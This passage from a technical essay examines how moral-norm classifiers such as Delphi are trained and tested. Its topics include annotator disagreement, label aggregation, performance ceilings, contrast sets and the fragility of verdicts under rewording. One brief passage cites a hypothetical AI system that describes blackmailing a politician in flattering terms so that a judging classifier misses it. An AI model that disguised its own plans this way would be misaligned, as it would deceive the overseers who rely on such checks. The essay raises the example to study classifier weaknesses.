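where ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges are then worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, the difference looked statistically significant only if one ignored the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports even stronger dependence. All nine model judges were wrong on 51 items. But on 22 of these, no answer had the support of half the human annotators, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority answers. Neither study was about social norms, but both give reason not to replace five people with five models and treat the votes as independent.

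Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that annotators share. Experienced moderators could supply these examples for a forum's rules. For the NormBank entry about Cambodian New Year, the designers would need someone who knows the holiday, and adding more American annotators would help little.

Extra votes can also be a poor use of the labeling budget when errors are purely random. Three votes per scenario reduce the noise from 20% to 10.4%, which lowers the relative number of scenarios in the bound from 2.8 to 1.6. But each scenario then needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises from 2.8 to 4.8 units. If new scenarios cost little, training on more scenarios with one label each is cheaper. Repeated labels are more useful in the test set, because label errors distort measured accuracy and adding scenarios doesn't correct this.

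### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

A simple vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They designed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. For norm labels, it works like this:

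1. Make a first guess at each scenario's label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each annotator answers "applies" when the norm applies and when it doesn't. These rates form the annotator's confusion matrix. Also calculate how common each label is.
3. Use the rates to calculate a new probability for each scenario's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

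Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(applies | answers) ∝ P(applies) × P(answer₁ | applies) × P(answer₂ | applies) × …

Suppose the norm applies to half of all scenarios. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana says the norm applies, while the other two say it doesn't. The product for "applies" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for "does not apply" it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the norm applies is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80%, so Ana's answer outweighs the other two. If the norm applied to only 20% of scenarios, the same answers would give a probability of 50%.

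Because the method estimates how often an annotator gives each answer separately for each true label, it can also correct for an annotator that favors one answer. Suppose a language model answers "applies" in 95% of the cases where a norm applies and in 40% of those where it doesn't. An answer of "applies" then raises the odds that the norm applies by a factor of 2.4 (0.95/0.40), while "does not apply" lowers them by a factor of 12 (0.60/0.05).

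The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. Errors that annotators share violate this assumption. The method has no outside source of truth, so it estimates each annotator's accuracy from how well their answers fit everyone else's. If only one annotator knows about Cambodian New Year, the method may rate that annotator as unreliable and give their future answers less weight. It can do the same to someone with unusual but sincere values.

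In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the Dawid–Skene method was no more accurate overall than a plain majority vote. Its accuracy was 70.7% against the vote's 72.0% on one dataset, 77.6% against 77.7% on another, and 89.5% against 88.7% on a third. The two tied at 92.7% on the fourth. The method is likely to help more with a crowd of mixed ability than with a panel of models that make the same mistakes.

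### The ceiling where people disagree

Suppose 70% of people think the quiet norm applies in the lobby and 30% think it doesn't. A classifier that returns one answer can agree with at most 70% of them. If people split this way on half the scenarios in a dataset and agree completely on the other half, the highest possible agreement is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%. A better model or more data can't raise this limit.

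Designers can remove the ceiling on a classifier's measured score by testing against the majority label. A classifier could then score 100% even though 30% of people would reject its answer about the lobby. Small groups of annotators also often miss the majority view. If three annotators are chosen at random from a population split 70 to 30, there is a 21.6% chance that most of them hold the minority view. With five annotators, the chance is 16.3%. Majority labels can therefore be noisy even when no annotator has made a mistake.

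*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) estimates the best score a classifier could reach on real moral judgments. Its data are 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with 626,714 votes taken from the comments. Voters chose among five answers: the anecdote's author is in the wrong (29.8% of votes), the other person is (54.4%), everybody is (4.8%), nobody is (8.9%), or more information is needed (2.1%). Half the anecdotes had eight votes or fewer, which is too few to determine how the community as a whole was split.

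In one anecdote, the author closes the door on a salesperson who hasn't yet said a word. All seven voters blamed the salesperson, but this doesn't prove that the whole forum would. If there were only two possible answers and every split were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after seven matching votes would be 8/9, or 89%. Lourie and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning:

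pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α)

Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ)

Here pᵢ contains the shares of the community that would give each answer to anecdote i, and Yᵢ contains the counts from the Nᵢ people who voted. The Dirichlet distribution, whose α is unrelated to Krippendorff's, is fitted to the whole dataset and describes how lopsided the splits usually are. Combined with an anecdote's own votes, it gives a range of plausible splits. The estimate is the average score, over that range, of a hypothetical oracle that knows the true split but not how the particular voters answered. In simulations, the estimate was within 0.6% of the oracle's true F1 for data like the anecdotes, and within 3.1% when each item had only three labels.

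Lourie and colleagues also built a set of 10,000 short dilemmas, in which workers choose the less ethical of two actions. In one, all five workers said it was less ethical to ask a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The table compares the best model scores with the estimated ceilings. Higher F1 and lower cross-entropy are better.

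| | Anecdotes: F1 | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.305 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The best model came close to the highest achievable score on the dilemmas, but got less than half of the achievable F1 on the anecdotes. This F1 weights the five answers equally, so a model that rarely recognises "everybody" or "nobody" loses a lot of points. Cross-entropy is fairer because it compares the model's probabilities with the actual split of votes, but the model's score of 1.030 is still poor. Assigning equal probability to all five answers would give 1.609, and always predicting the overall vote shares would give roughly 1.13, which is not much worse than the model.

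People's scores were also well below the highest achievable score. Lourie and colleagues consider human scores misleadingly low on ambiguous questions, because one person's answer can't represent a divided community.

The models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards, so the gap is weak evidence of what is possible now. The ceilings depend on the voters and would remain for any model that predicts how an anonymous community member will vote.

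The estimate counts every difference between voters as real disagreement. Some differences will come from people misreading a story, and others from errors by the program that extracted votes from comments, whose F1 averaged 92%. Without those errors, the ceiling would be higher. The method also assumes that people vote independently, but commenters on Reddit can read one another's answers. Lourie and colleagues used only comments that replied directly to the post, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

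### Training on a majority, a distribution or individuals

The simplest way to handle disagreement in training is to keep only the majority label. If 70% of annotators say that a norm applies, the training label is "applies", and the classifier's loss falls as its predicted probability approaches 1. At 0.99, the loss is only 0.01.

With soft labels, the target is the distribution of answers:

L = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

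where p is the predicted probability of "applies". The loss is 1.39 at p = 0.99 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. The classifier therefore learns to report how divided people are.

Lourie and colleagues compared several such methods on held-out anecdotes, using RoBERTa each time.

| Training target | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.278 | 1.043 |
| Share of votes for each answer | 0.346 | 1.027 |
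| Every vote as a separate example | 0.239 | 1.045 |
| Vote counts with a Dirichlet output | 0.296 | 1.027 |

Soft labels gave the best F1 and tied for the best cross-entropy, but the gain in cross-entropy was small. Treating every vote as a separate example worked badly, probably because some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others and dominate training.

The Dirichlet output separates two kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary classifier's output of 0.5 can represent either a confident prediction that people are evenly split or a prediction that they all agree, with either label equally likely. A Dirichlet output gives a distribution over possible splits, which is narrow around one half in the first case and concentrated near 0 and 1 in the second. This helps a designer who wants to send contested cases to a human and collect more data on cases where the model can't predict people's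 judgments.

Soft labels still leave out each annotator's identity. If the same 30% of annotators always disagree with the rest, the classifier is trained only on 70-to-30 splits. Ren and colleagues tried to keep a record of who gave which answer by adding an "Annotator Layer" to BERT. Their data consisted of 35,108 tweets, most of them labelled by three or four of the 23 annotators. For each of five moral values, the model predicted whether a particular annotator had marked a tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither.

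They tested two versions. The simpler one adds three numbers for each annotator to the model's scores for the three answers, so it can learn that someone marks "harm" more readily than most. The larger version uses 771 numbers per annotator to give each one a linear function of the text's features. It can learn, for example, that someone sees harm in political insults but not in jokes. The table shows the F1 for predicting individual answers.

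| Model | Purity | Authority | Loyalty | Care | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.3 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| Three numbers per annotator | 62.7 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Linear function per annotator | 72.9 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 72.8 |

BERT alone predicts the same answer from every annotator for a given tweet, so disagreement limits its score. A model that also takes the annotator's identity as input can exceed this limit. The gains were largest for purity and authority, two of the values on which annotators agreed least.

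Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a learnable feature and not noise. Their results do show that much of it is systematic, since an annotator's identity wouldn't help predict purely random errors. But an annotator who misunderstood the definition of purity, or who ticks "neither" when tired of the task, would also be predictable. Replacing the three learned numbers with each annotator's overall label frequencies worked about equally well, which suggests that much of the simpler version's gain comes from how readily people use each label. Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' demographics or political views, so they couldn't check whether the patterns match the annotators' values.

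The larger version also did substantially worse than BERT alone at predicting a single combined label for each tweet. Ren and colleagues produced this label by having the model predict all 23 annotators' answers and averaging the probabilities. Many of these predictions were guesses about unfamiliar material, because some groups of annotators had never labelled the same tweets. The three-number version did about as well as BERT alone on this test.

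The right training target depends on the classifier's purpose. A forum deciding whether to keep or remove a comment needs one answer, and a majority vote of its moderators is a sensible way to get it. Soft labels suit a tool that flags contested cases for review. Modelling individual annotators is useful when the designers want to know how different groups would answer. However, it requires many labels from each person, and the model has no parameters for anyone outside the annotator pool. Most annotators will also have seen too few cases involving a rare norm for the model to learn anything about their views on it.

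### Whether an average of judgments can be an ethics

All these methods predict what people will say. Talat and colleagues object to using such predictions as moral judgments, however accurate they are. They first made this objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and developed it in their 2022 paper.

Talat and colleagues compare crowdsourced morality to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but the ox had a weight that anyone could check on a scale, and they consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. An average of moral judgments tends to reflect the status quo, which can be unjust. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which the majority holds in some parts of Europe. A classifier trained on representative labels from those places could learn the prejudice and still score well on a test made from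 the same labels.

Slavery once had wide support, and people changed their minds through argument and dissent. Talat and colleagues conclude that ethics depends on continuing debate, and that people can debate a norm only if they know which one is at issue and are able to contest it. A model that averages past answers doesn't identify the norm or give people a way to contest it.

They also argue that a model can't output moral verdicts and remain purely descriptive. Calling an action wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it, so the output "it's wrong" is prescriptive even if the system's designers only meant to predict an opinion. Nobody in particular is answerable for that verdict. Crowdworkers can defend their own judgments, but they don't control how a model combines those judgments into new ones.

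Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their preprint. They distinguish the descriptive claim "people think abandoning babies is bad" from the prescriptive claim "abandoning babies is bad", and say that Delphi's outputs can be read as descriptive claims. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They don't give the further argument needed to treat the dominant opinion as binding, and they oppose using Delphi as a moral authority.

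Comparing Delphi to a survey is fair as an account of what its developers intended, but its output doesn't read like a survey result. A survey reports what percentage of a named population gave each answer. Delphi returns only "it's wrong", so a user has to remember that this means "American crowdworkers would probably say it's wrong". Training on soft labels would make possible an output such as "about 70% of our annotators, mostly white Americans, would call this wrong", which would fit the comparison much better.

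Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgments are a poor basis for a normative system, because the system would contradict itself. But conflicting inputs are no objection in principle, since, as Jiang and colleagues point out, moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they are consistent, a method called reflective equilibrium. A majority vote doesn't carry out this revision, however, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way reflective equilibrium requires.

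Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether averages can approach moral truth. They note that someone who believes in objective moral facts could compare the average to many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where individual errors cancel out. Even if such facts exist, errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent, and a prejudice common to most of a society is a shared error. Adding more people from that society would make the average more stable without making it less prejudiced.

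In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model built only from crowdsourced judgments is susceptible to the workers' shared prejudices, and they propose correcting it with explicit principles of justice. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. Other researchers have also become cautious about majority labels. Machidon and colleagues, for example, call theirs a pragmatic comparison point and not moral ground truth.

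A classifier's predictions are hardest to treat as only descriptive when they control something. If a program blocks a game character's action because the predicted verdict is "wrong", the prediction works as a rule for that character, whatever the designers intended. A prediction also works as a rule when a moderation tool uses it to remove a comment. But a forum has written rules, and a user can appeal to a moderator who is responsible for the decision. If the tool also names the rule it applied, the user can dispute whether the comment broke that rule.

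## Testing the classifier on altered scenarios

Designers test a classifier on thousands of scenarios before release. They usually hold back a random part of the labelled data and count how often the classifier's outputs match the labels. Delphi's 92.8% accuracy was measured this way. But the held-out scenarios come from the same sources as the training scenarios, so they share the same patterns of wording and the same gaps.

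### What held-out accuracy misses

A test set with the same gaps as the training set can't reveal a classifier's shortcuts. If nearly every library scenario in both sets involves noise, the classifier may label any scenario containing the word "library" as rude, even one about a quiet reader, and still score well.

Classifiers do use shortcuts of this kind. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), the source of 144,000 of the Norm Bank's items, reports that its classifiers were adept at exploiting lexical correlations, in which certain words tend to appear with one label.

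Rare norms are a problem even without shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues had 98,627 test items for Delphi. If a norm is relevant to one case in 5,000, the test set should contain about

98,627 × 1/5,000 ≈ 20 cases

Suppose Delphi gets all 20 right. If its true error rate on this norm is r, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance falls below 5% only when r is greater than

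1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Even with a perfect score, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 correct answers in a row, and a random test set would need about 1.5 million items to contain that many cases.

The 14% limit is optimistic because the calculation treats the 20 items as independent. A program wrote an average of five or six versions of each judgment in the Norm Bank. If all versions of a judgment end up in the test set together, the 20 items represent about four judgments, and the limit rises to 53%. If some versions end up in the training set, the classifier has already seen close variants of the test items, and a perfect score is even weaker evidence.

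### Building a contrast set

Designers can write the missing scenarios themselves. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposes that experts edit existing test items slightly so that the correct label changes. A model that has learned the difference should change its answer too.

This invented example tests a classifier on the norm "be quiet in a library".

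| Scenario | Does the norm apply? | Does the person follow it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking loudly in a library | Yes | No | Original |
| Whispering in a library | Yes | Yes | Changes conformity |
| Speaking loudly in a library that is no longer in use | No | – | Changes applicability |
| Speaking loudly in a library on a Tuesday | Yes | No | Should change nothing |
| Speaking loudly in an archive reading room | Yes | No | Removes the word "library" |

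A classifier that relies only on the words "library" and "loudly" gets the first, second and fourth scenarios right but the disused library and the reading room wrong.

The last two edits keep the original label, so they don't strictly belong to a contrast set, but they catch classifiers that change their answer when they shouldn't. Designers need both kinds of edit and should report the two scores separately, because a classifier that never changes its answer passes every edit that keeps the label, and one that reacts to any change passes many of the edits that alter it.

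Contrast sets also differ from adversarial examples, which change a model's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. People usually write adversarial examples to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, whereas experts write contrast sets without any one model in mind. Gardner and colleagues advise against training a model on contrast sets, because it could learn new shortcuts from them.

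A strict scoring method gives credit only when the classifier gets every scenario in a set right. A classifier that is right on 90% of individual scenarios would get all five in the table right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), if its errors are independent.

For a rare norm, writing 299 test cases takes much less work than labelling 1.5 million random ones. But the result covers only the edits somebody thought of, and Gardner and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on how well the model's boundary matches the true one. It also doesn't estimate the error rate in use, because the designers chose the mix of cases. Estimating that rate still requires a random sample of real inputs.

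### The hard test sets of ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues made an early attempt at harder tests with the ETHICS dataset in 2020. For its short everyday scenarios, they required workers to write one action that was clearly wrong and another that wasn't, using similar wording for both. For the parts on justice and duties, they gave a model credit only if it classified a whole group of related examples correctly. Random guessing scores about 6.3% on those parts.

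They built a second test set by adversarial filtration. They trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples, measured the models' losses on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The examples with the highest average loss became the Hard Test set. The ordinary test set was a sample of the rest.

| Model | Everyday morality, ordinary | Everyday morality, hard | All five parts, ordinary | All five parts, hard |
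|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3 with examples | 73.3% | 66.0% | 39.3% | 32.3% |

RoBERTa-large lost 27 points on the hard set for everyday morality. Part of this drop comes from the filter, which collects whatever its two models got wrong, including any mislabeled examples. Those two models were small models related to BERT and RoBERTa, which probably explains why BERT-base scored below chance. GPT-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not train on the dataset, lost only 7 points. The hard set results therefore show that a score of 90% depended heavily on easy examples, but they don't show how often a classifier will fail in use.

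Hendrycks and colleagues also found that irrelevant details could change a verdict. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that "I advised Lauren to get her ovaries sterilized to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong. Changing the name to Ruth lowered the probability to 46%, which reversed the verdict because the original probability was already close to 50%.

### Small edits to Moral Stories

Fitzgerald (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*. Each record in the Moral Stories dataset contains a norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action and its consequence. The classifier reads all of this and labels the action moral or immoral. Emelin and colleagues' classifier was 99.8% accurate, and Fitzgerald's replica, based on the language model RoBERTa, was 99.55% accurate. Fitzgerald then edited the first 333 records in several ways.

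| Edit | Items | Should the label change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – | 99.6% |
| Different gender or name | 324 | No | 100% |
| Misleading norm | 180 | No | 98.3% |
| Loaded wording, direct | 227 | No | 77.1% |
| Loaded wording, indirect | 101 | No | 59.4% |
| Different facts, all kinds | 188 | Yes | 51.6% |
| – Setting | 35 | Yes | 71.4% |
| – Behaviour | 107 | Yes | 51.4% |
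| – Object | 23 | Yes | 26.1% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98.8% for misleading norms, slightly more than its results table.)

The replica scored 51.6%, so it changed its answer in about half the cases where it should have. Guessing between the two labels would give a similar score, but a classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero, since it would have kept repeating the original labels. The replica did worst when Fitzgerald changed an object, for example by turning the cigarettes that a child gives her classmates into candy cigarettes. It got only 6 of these 23 items right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between 10% and 48%.

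Some of the new labels are doubtful. In one original record, George calls 911 after scraping his arm on a nail, and the label is "immoral" because the cut is minor. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and changed the label to "moral". In the altered version, the cut still hardly bled and the ambulance crew were still annoyed, and many people would say that a scrape from a rusty nail needs a tetanus shot, not an ambulance. If the classifier answered "immoral" here, it may well have been right. The paper does not report that a second person checked the labels.

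The edits also vary in size. Fitzgerald describes changes of as few as three to five words, but some are much larger. In one original record, Lori spends a few days of her week off relaxing at the beach. In the edited version, she leaves her newborn in its crib to go there and returns to find the baby dead.

Loaded wording is a different kind of test because it is meant to make the description more flattering or hostile without changing the facts. Direct versions state a verdict, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.1% on these. Indirect versions only hint at a verdict, for example by having Murray "threateningly" put out a hand for a cat to sniff, and accuracy fell further, to 59.4%. Some of the indirect edits may have changed the facts, since a threatening gesture is arguably a different act, and Fitzgerald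 makes a similar point.

This weakness matters most when the person or program being judged also writes the description. Fitzgerald imagines an AI system that describes blackmailing a politician as helping him reorient his policy objectives. In the text-game experiments, the classifier worked on short game commands and descriptions, but a more general agent might describe its own plans.

### Whether the classifier ignored the norm

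Misleading norms hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. For instance, Fitzgerald replaced "It's rude to wake people up" with a norm against letting people sleep in too late. The classifier made about one mistake on 68 other records in which the new norm directly reversed the old one's judgment.

One explanation is that the classifier had learned to ignore the norm. But it also read the action's consequence, which can reveal the answer. If the ambulance crew are annoyed and George feels embarrassed, a reader can guess that he did something wrong without knowing any norm about ambulances. Fitzgerald writes that the data combine each action with both moral and immoral consequences, which would make the consequence useless as a clue. However, in all five original records printed in the paper's appendix, the action and consequence match.

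Earlier results suggest that norms do make a difference when less information is available. Fitzgerald reports that the classifier built by Emelin and colleagues was right 84% of the time when it read only the action and 92% when it also read the norm. Accuracy rose to 99% when the situation, intention and consequence were added. A classifier might therefore use the norm when it has little other information, and give it almost no weight when the consequence is enough to decide the answer. Fitzgerald did not test this, which would require swapping the norms in records without consequences.

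The scoring also rewards a classifier for ignoring the norm. Fitzgerald kept the original labels, arguing that a norm written next to a story doesn't change whether the action is moral. That is reasonable for a classifier that outputs moral verdicts, but ignoring the norm would be a serious failure in one that judges whether an action conforms to a given norm, because its answers should depend on that norm.

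Fitzgerald's study is a useful warning, but it is small. One author wrote the edits, all of them come from 333 records, and the tests cover a single kind of classifier, built on a language model from 2019. The drop to about 51% shows that a classifier can be nearly perfect on held-out data and still fail often on altered scenarios, but it is not a good estimate of how often other classifiers fail.

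### Delphi's 259 situations

Delphi did much better on a test designed by its own developers. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context of varying complexity to simple actions, then compared Delphi's judgments with people's. When the added context changed people's judgment of an action, Delphi's judgment always shifted in the same direction. In 74.5% of cases, the size of the shift also matched. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's.

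A simple word-matching rule would fail on some of the published examples. Delphi calls throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meat ball rude. It still calls speaking loudly in a library rude if the speaker has lied about a fire, even though the description mentions a fire, which might otherwise excuse the noise.

This result is compatible with Fitzgerald's, partly because the two were scored differently. If people think an action is bad but its altered version is good, a classifier that moves only from "bad" to "neutral" has shifted in the right direction but by the wrong amount, as Delphi did in about a quarter of its shifts. Fitzgerald gave credit only when a classifier reached the new label.

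The edits also differ. In "killing a bear to save a child", the added words make up half the text and supply a moral reason. In George's story, one added word changes the correct label, even though several sentences still fit the old one. A classifier could easily handle the first kind of edit and miss the second.

Training probably matters as well. Delphi's training data include many actions both with and without context, so it was trained on examples of how context changes a judgment. It is also a far larger model than the RoBERTa classifier, which was trained on about 20,000 records in which other parts of the story could reveal the answer. Testing both classifiers on both sets of edits would help separate these explanations, but nobody has published such a comparison.

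A perfect score on direction is also less conclusive than it would be on a random sample of altered scenarios, where 259 successes would put the failure rate below about 1.2%. Jiang and colleagues chose the 259 situations, and many share a base action. "Ignoring a phone call" alone appears with more than a dozen different contexts among the published examples.

### Retelling everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026), a larger study, tested general language models on edits that should mostly not change the verdict. It used 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

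GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everybody or nobody was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict. Altogether they made about 129,000 judgments of rewritten dilemmas. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while leaving the dilemma unchanged.

| Change | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
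|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | An added sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First person, without the forum's jargon | Ends with "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Third person | "The main person" replaces "I" | 27.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | In a separate system message | 22.5% |
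| No instructions | The dilemma alone | 55.0% |

Models can also change their verdict when they read the same text twice. When they judged each original dilemma three times, at least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within this noise. Their comparison slightly overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than the single run on each edited text. One extra run on the original would probably differ from the majority verdict only 3–6% of the time, so surface edits may have a small effect of their own. The effect of changing the narrator is clearly larger than the noise.

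Persuasive remarks are harder to interpret because they can contain real evidence. If most of the narrator's friends think he overreacted, a reader may reasonably take that into account. Surprisingly, when narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them slightly more often, by 1.9 percentage points. In one dilemma, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine questions her decision to drink tea. Replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four models to switch from blaming nobody to blaming him.

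The flips from changing the narrator aren't all mistakes either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how intentional an action seems or how close the people are. Removing the forum's jargon also removes a clue about whose norms the model should apply. They also adapted the prompts to the format of the text, and changes to the prompt alone flipped more than a fifth of verdicts. The 55% for dilemmas without instructions is the least reliable figure, because another model turned free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. When two people did the same for a sample of the answers, they agreed only 66% of the time.

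Verdicts flipped mostly in ambiguous dilemmas. Those that blamed the other person flipped least, while those that blamed nobody or everybody flipped far more often. (The paper gives two different flip rates for "nobody" verdicts, 30.2% and 54.0%.) A model that gave different verdicts on repeated runs was also more likely to change its verdict after an edit. The same happened with Lauren and Ruth, where a small change was enough because the model's verdict was already uncertain.

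All four models are now well behind the best ones, but newer models can also be sensitive to wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated tasks, such as monitoring an industrial site where a leak has begun. They paraphrased each task in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. In the most extreme of the 135 combinations of model, task and severity, the share of runs in which the model took a particular action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases.

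### What carries over to trained classifiers

These two studies tested prompted models, and some of the instability they found doesn't affect a trained classifier. With fixed weights and no random sampling, a classifier always gives the same probabilities for the same text, so any change after an edit comes from the edit. A classifier that takes only a scenario as input also has no instructions to reword or move.

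Sensitivity to the narrator could carry over to a classifier, and it may be worse in one with narrow training data. The everyday-morality part of ETHICS consists of first-person accounts, so a classifier trained only on it has been given no labeled third-person stories. Designers can test for this sensitivity with little effort by having a language model retell their test scenarios and a person check a sample of the results. They should compare the probabilities as well as the labels, because a fall from 95% to 55% leaves the label unchanged but is much larger than the nine-point difference between Lauren and Ruth.

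Libert and colleagues also use a test that needs no correct labels. They increase one quantity, such as the harm from a chemical spill, in steps and keep everything else the same. A model's choice may change as the harm grows, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. The same idea works for classifiers that output a score. The pleasantness model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained fails this test because it gives −10.9 to seeing one starving child in Nigeria but −7.8 to seeing lots of starving people there.

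Once a classifier is in use, designers can run it on several retellings of each incoming scenario and send the case to a person when the answers differ. This would catch many undecided cases, but not errors from a shortcut that leads to the same wrong answer in every retelling.

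## Auditing a mapping that cannot be read

A trained classifier is opaque, meaning that no part of it can be read as a rule explaining why it produced an output. If it contained a list of norms and the conditions for each, a shortcut that leads to the same wrong answer in every retelling of a scenario would be easy to find.

A model can be public and still opaque. Jiang and colleagues released Delphi and its training data, so anyone can inspect its 11 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 350 years, and the reader still wouldn't know when Delphi labels an action rude.

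Suppose a moderation tool removes a comment as uncivil and the forum's owner asks for an audit. The auditor will want to know which norms the tool can select and what triggers each one, for instance whether the word "idiot" is enough. The owner may also ask whose judgments led to the removal, and whether changing the tool to allow the comment would let real insults through.

An auditor cannot answer any of these questions directly from the weights. The model uses the same weights for insults, libraries and funerals, so no single weight corresponds to a norm or its trigger. Each weight is also the sum of many small updates from different annotators' labels, with no record of who contributed what. A correction changes weights that other scenarios depend on, so the only way to learn its side effects is to run the model again.

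### Breaches that no check looks for

A system can first select the norms that apply to a scenario and then check whether the action breaches them. If it doesn't select a norm, no later check for breaches of that norm runs. Suppose it selects a norm in 95% of the cases where the norm applies, and the check then detects 99% of breaches. The system catches

0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94% of breaches

About six of every 100 breaches get through, five of them because the check never ran. Making the check 99.9% reliable would raise the share of breaches caught only to 94.9%, while raising the accuracy of norm selection to 99% would raise it to 98%.

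Some scenarios involve several norms. A joke about a colleague's illness might breach norms about privacy, kindness and keeping promises. If the system selects each norm 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it selects all three 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. If it always misses the three norms together, it selects all three 95% of the time. If it never misses more than one at a time, it does so 85% of the time.

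Missed norms are hard to notice because they draw no complaint. Someone wrongly flagged for a breach can object, but when the tool misses a norm, it reports "no breach found", just as it does for a harmless comment.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments breach a norm, and the tool flags 94 of them and nothing else. Reviewers who read every flagged comment will find no mistakes. The six missed breaches are among the 9,906 unflagged comments, and a random sample of 500 of these has only a 27% chance of including at least one. Auditing is harder still if the classifier outputs only a verdict, because reviewers then have no record of which norms it selected.

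Published evaluations rarely test this step. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and almost all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. The one possible exception is the set of text games annotated by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, where an agent has to find the relevant details in the game's text.

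The criticism also applies to most datasets for norm classifiers, though the 99% is a figure of speech. "Speaking loudly in a library" contains little except the facts that make the quiet norm relevant. In a long chat log, the only sign that a privacy norm applies may be half a sentence in which someone asks a friend not to pass something on. A selection rate measured on short scenarios therefore probably overstates performance on raw text.

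### Delphi's human-rights test

Auditors can learn a lot about a classifier without looking inside it. In systematic probing, they run many inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs. Contrast sets do this with a few handwritten edits, whereas a template can produce thousands of inputs.

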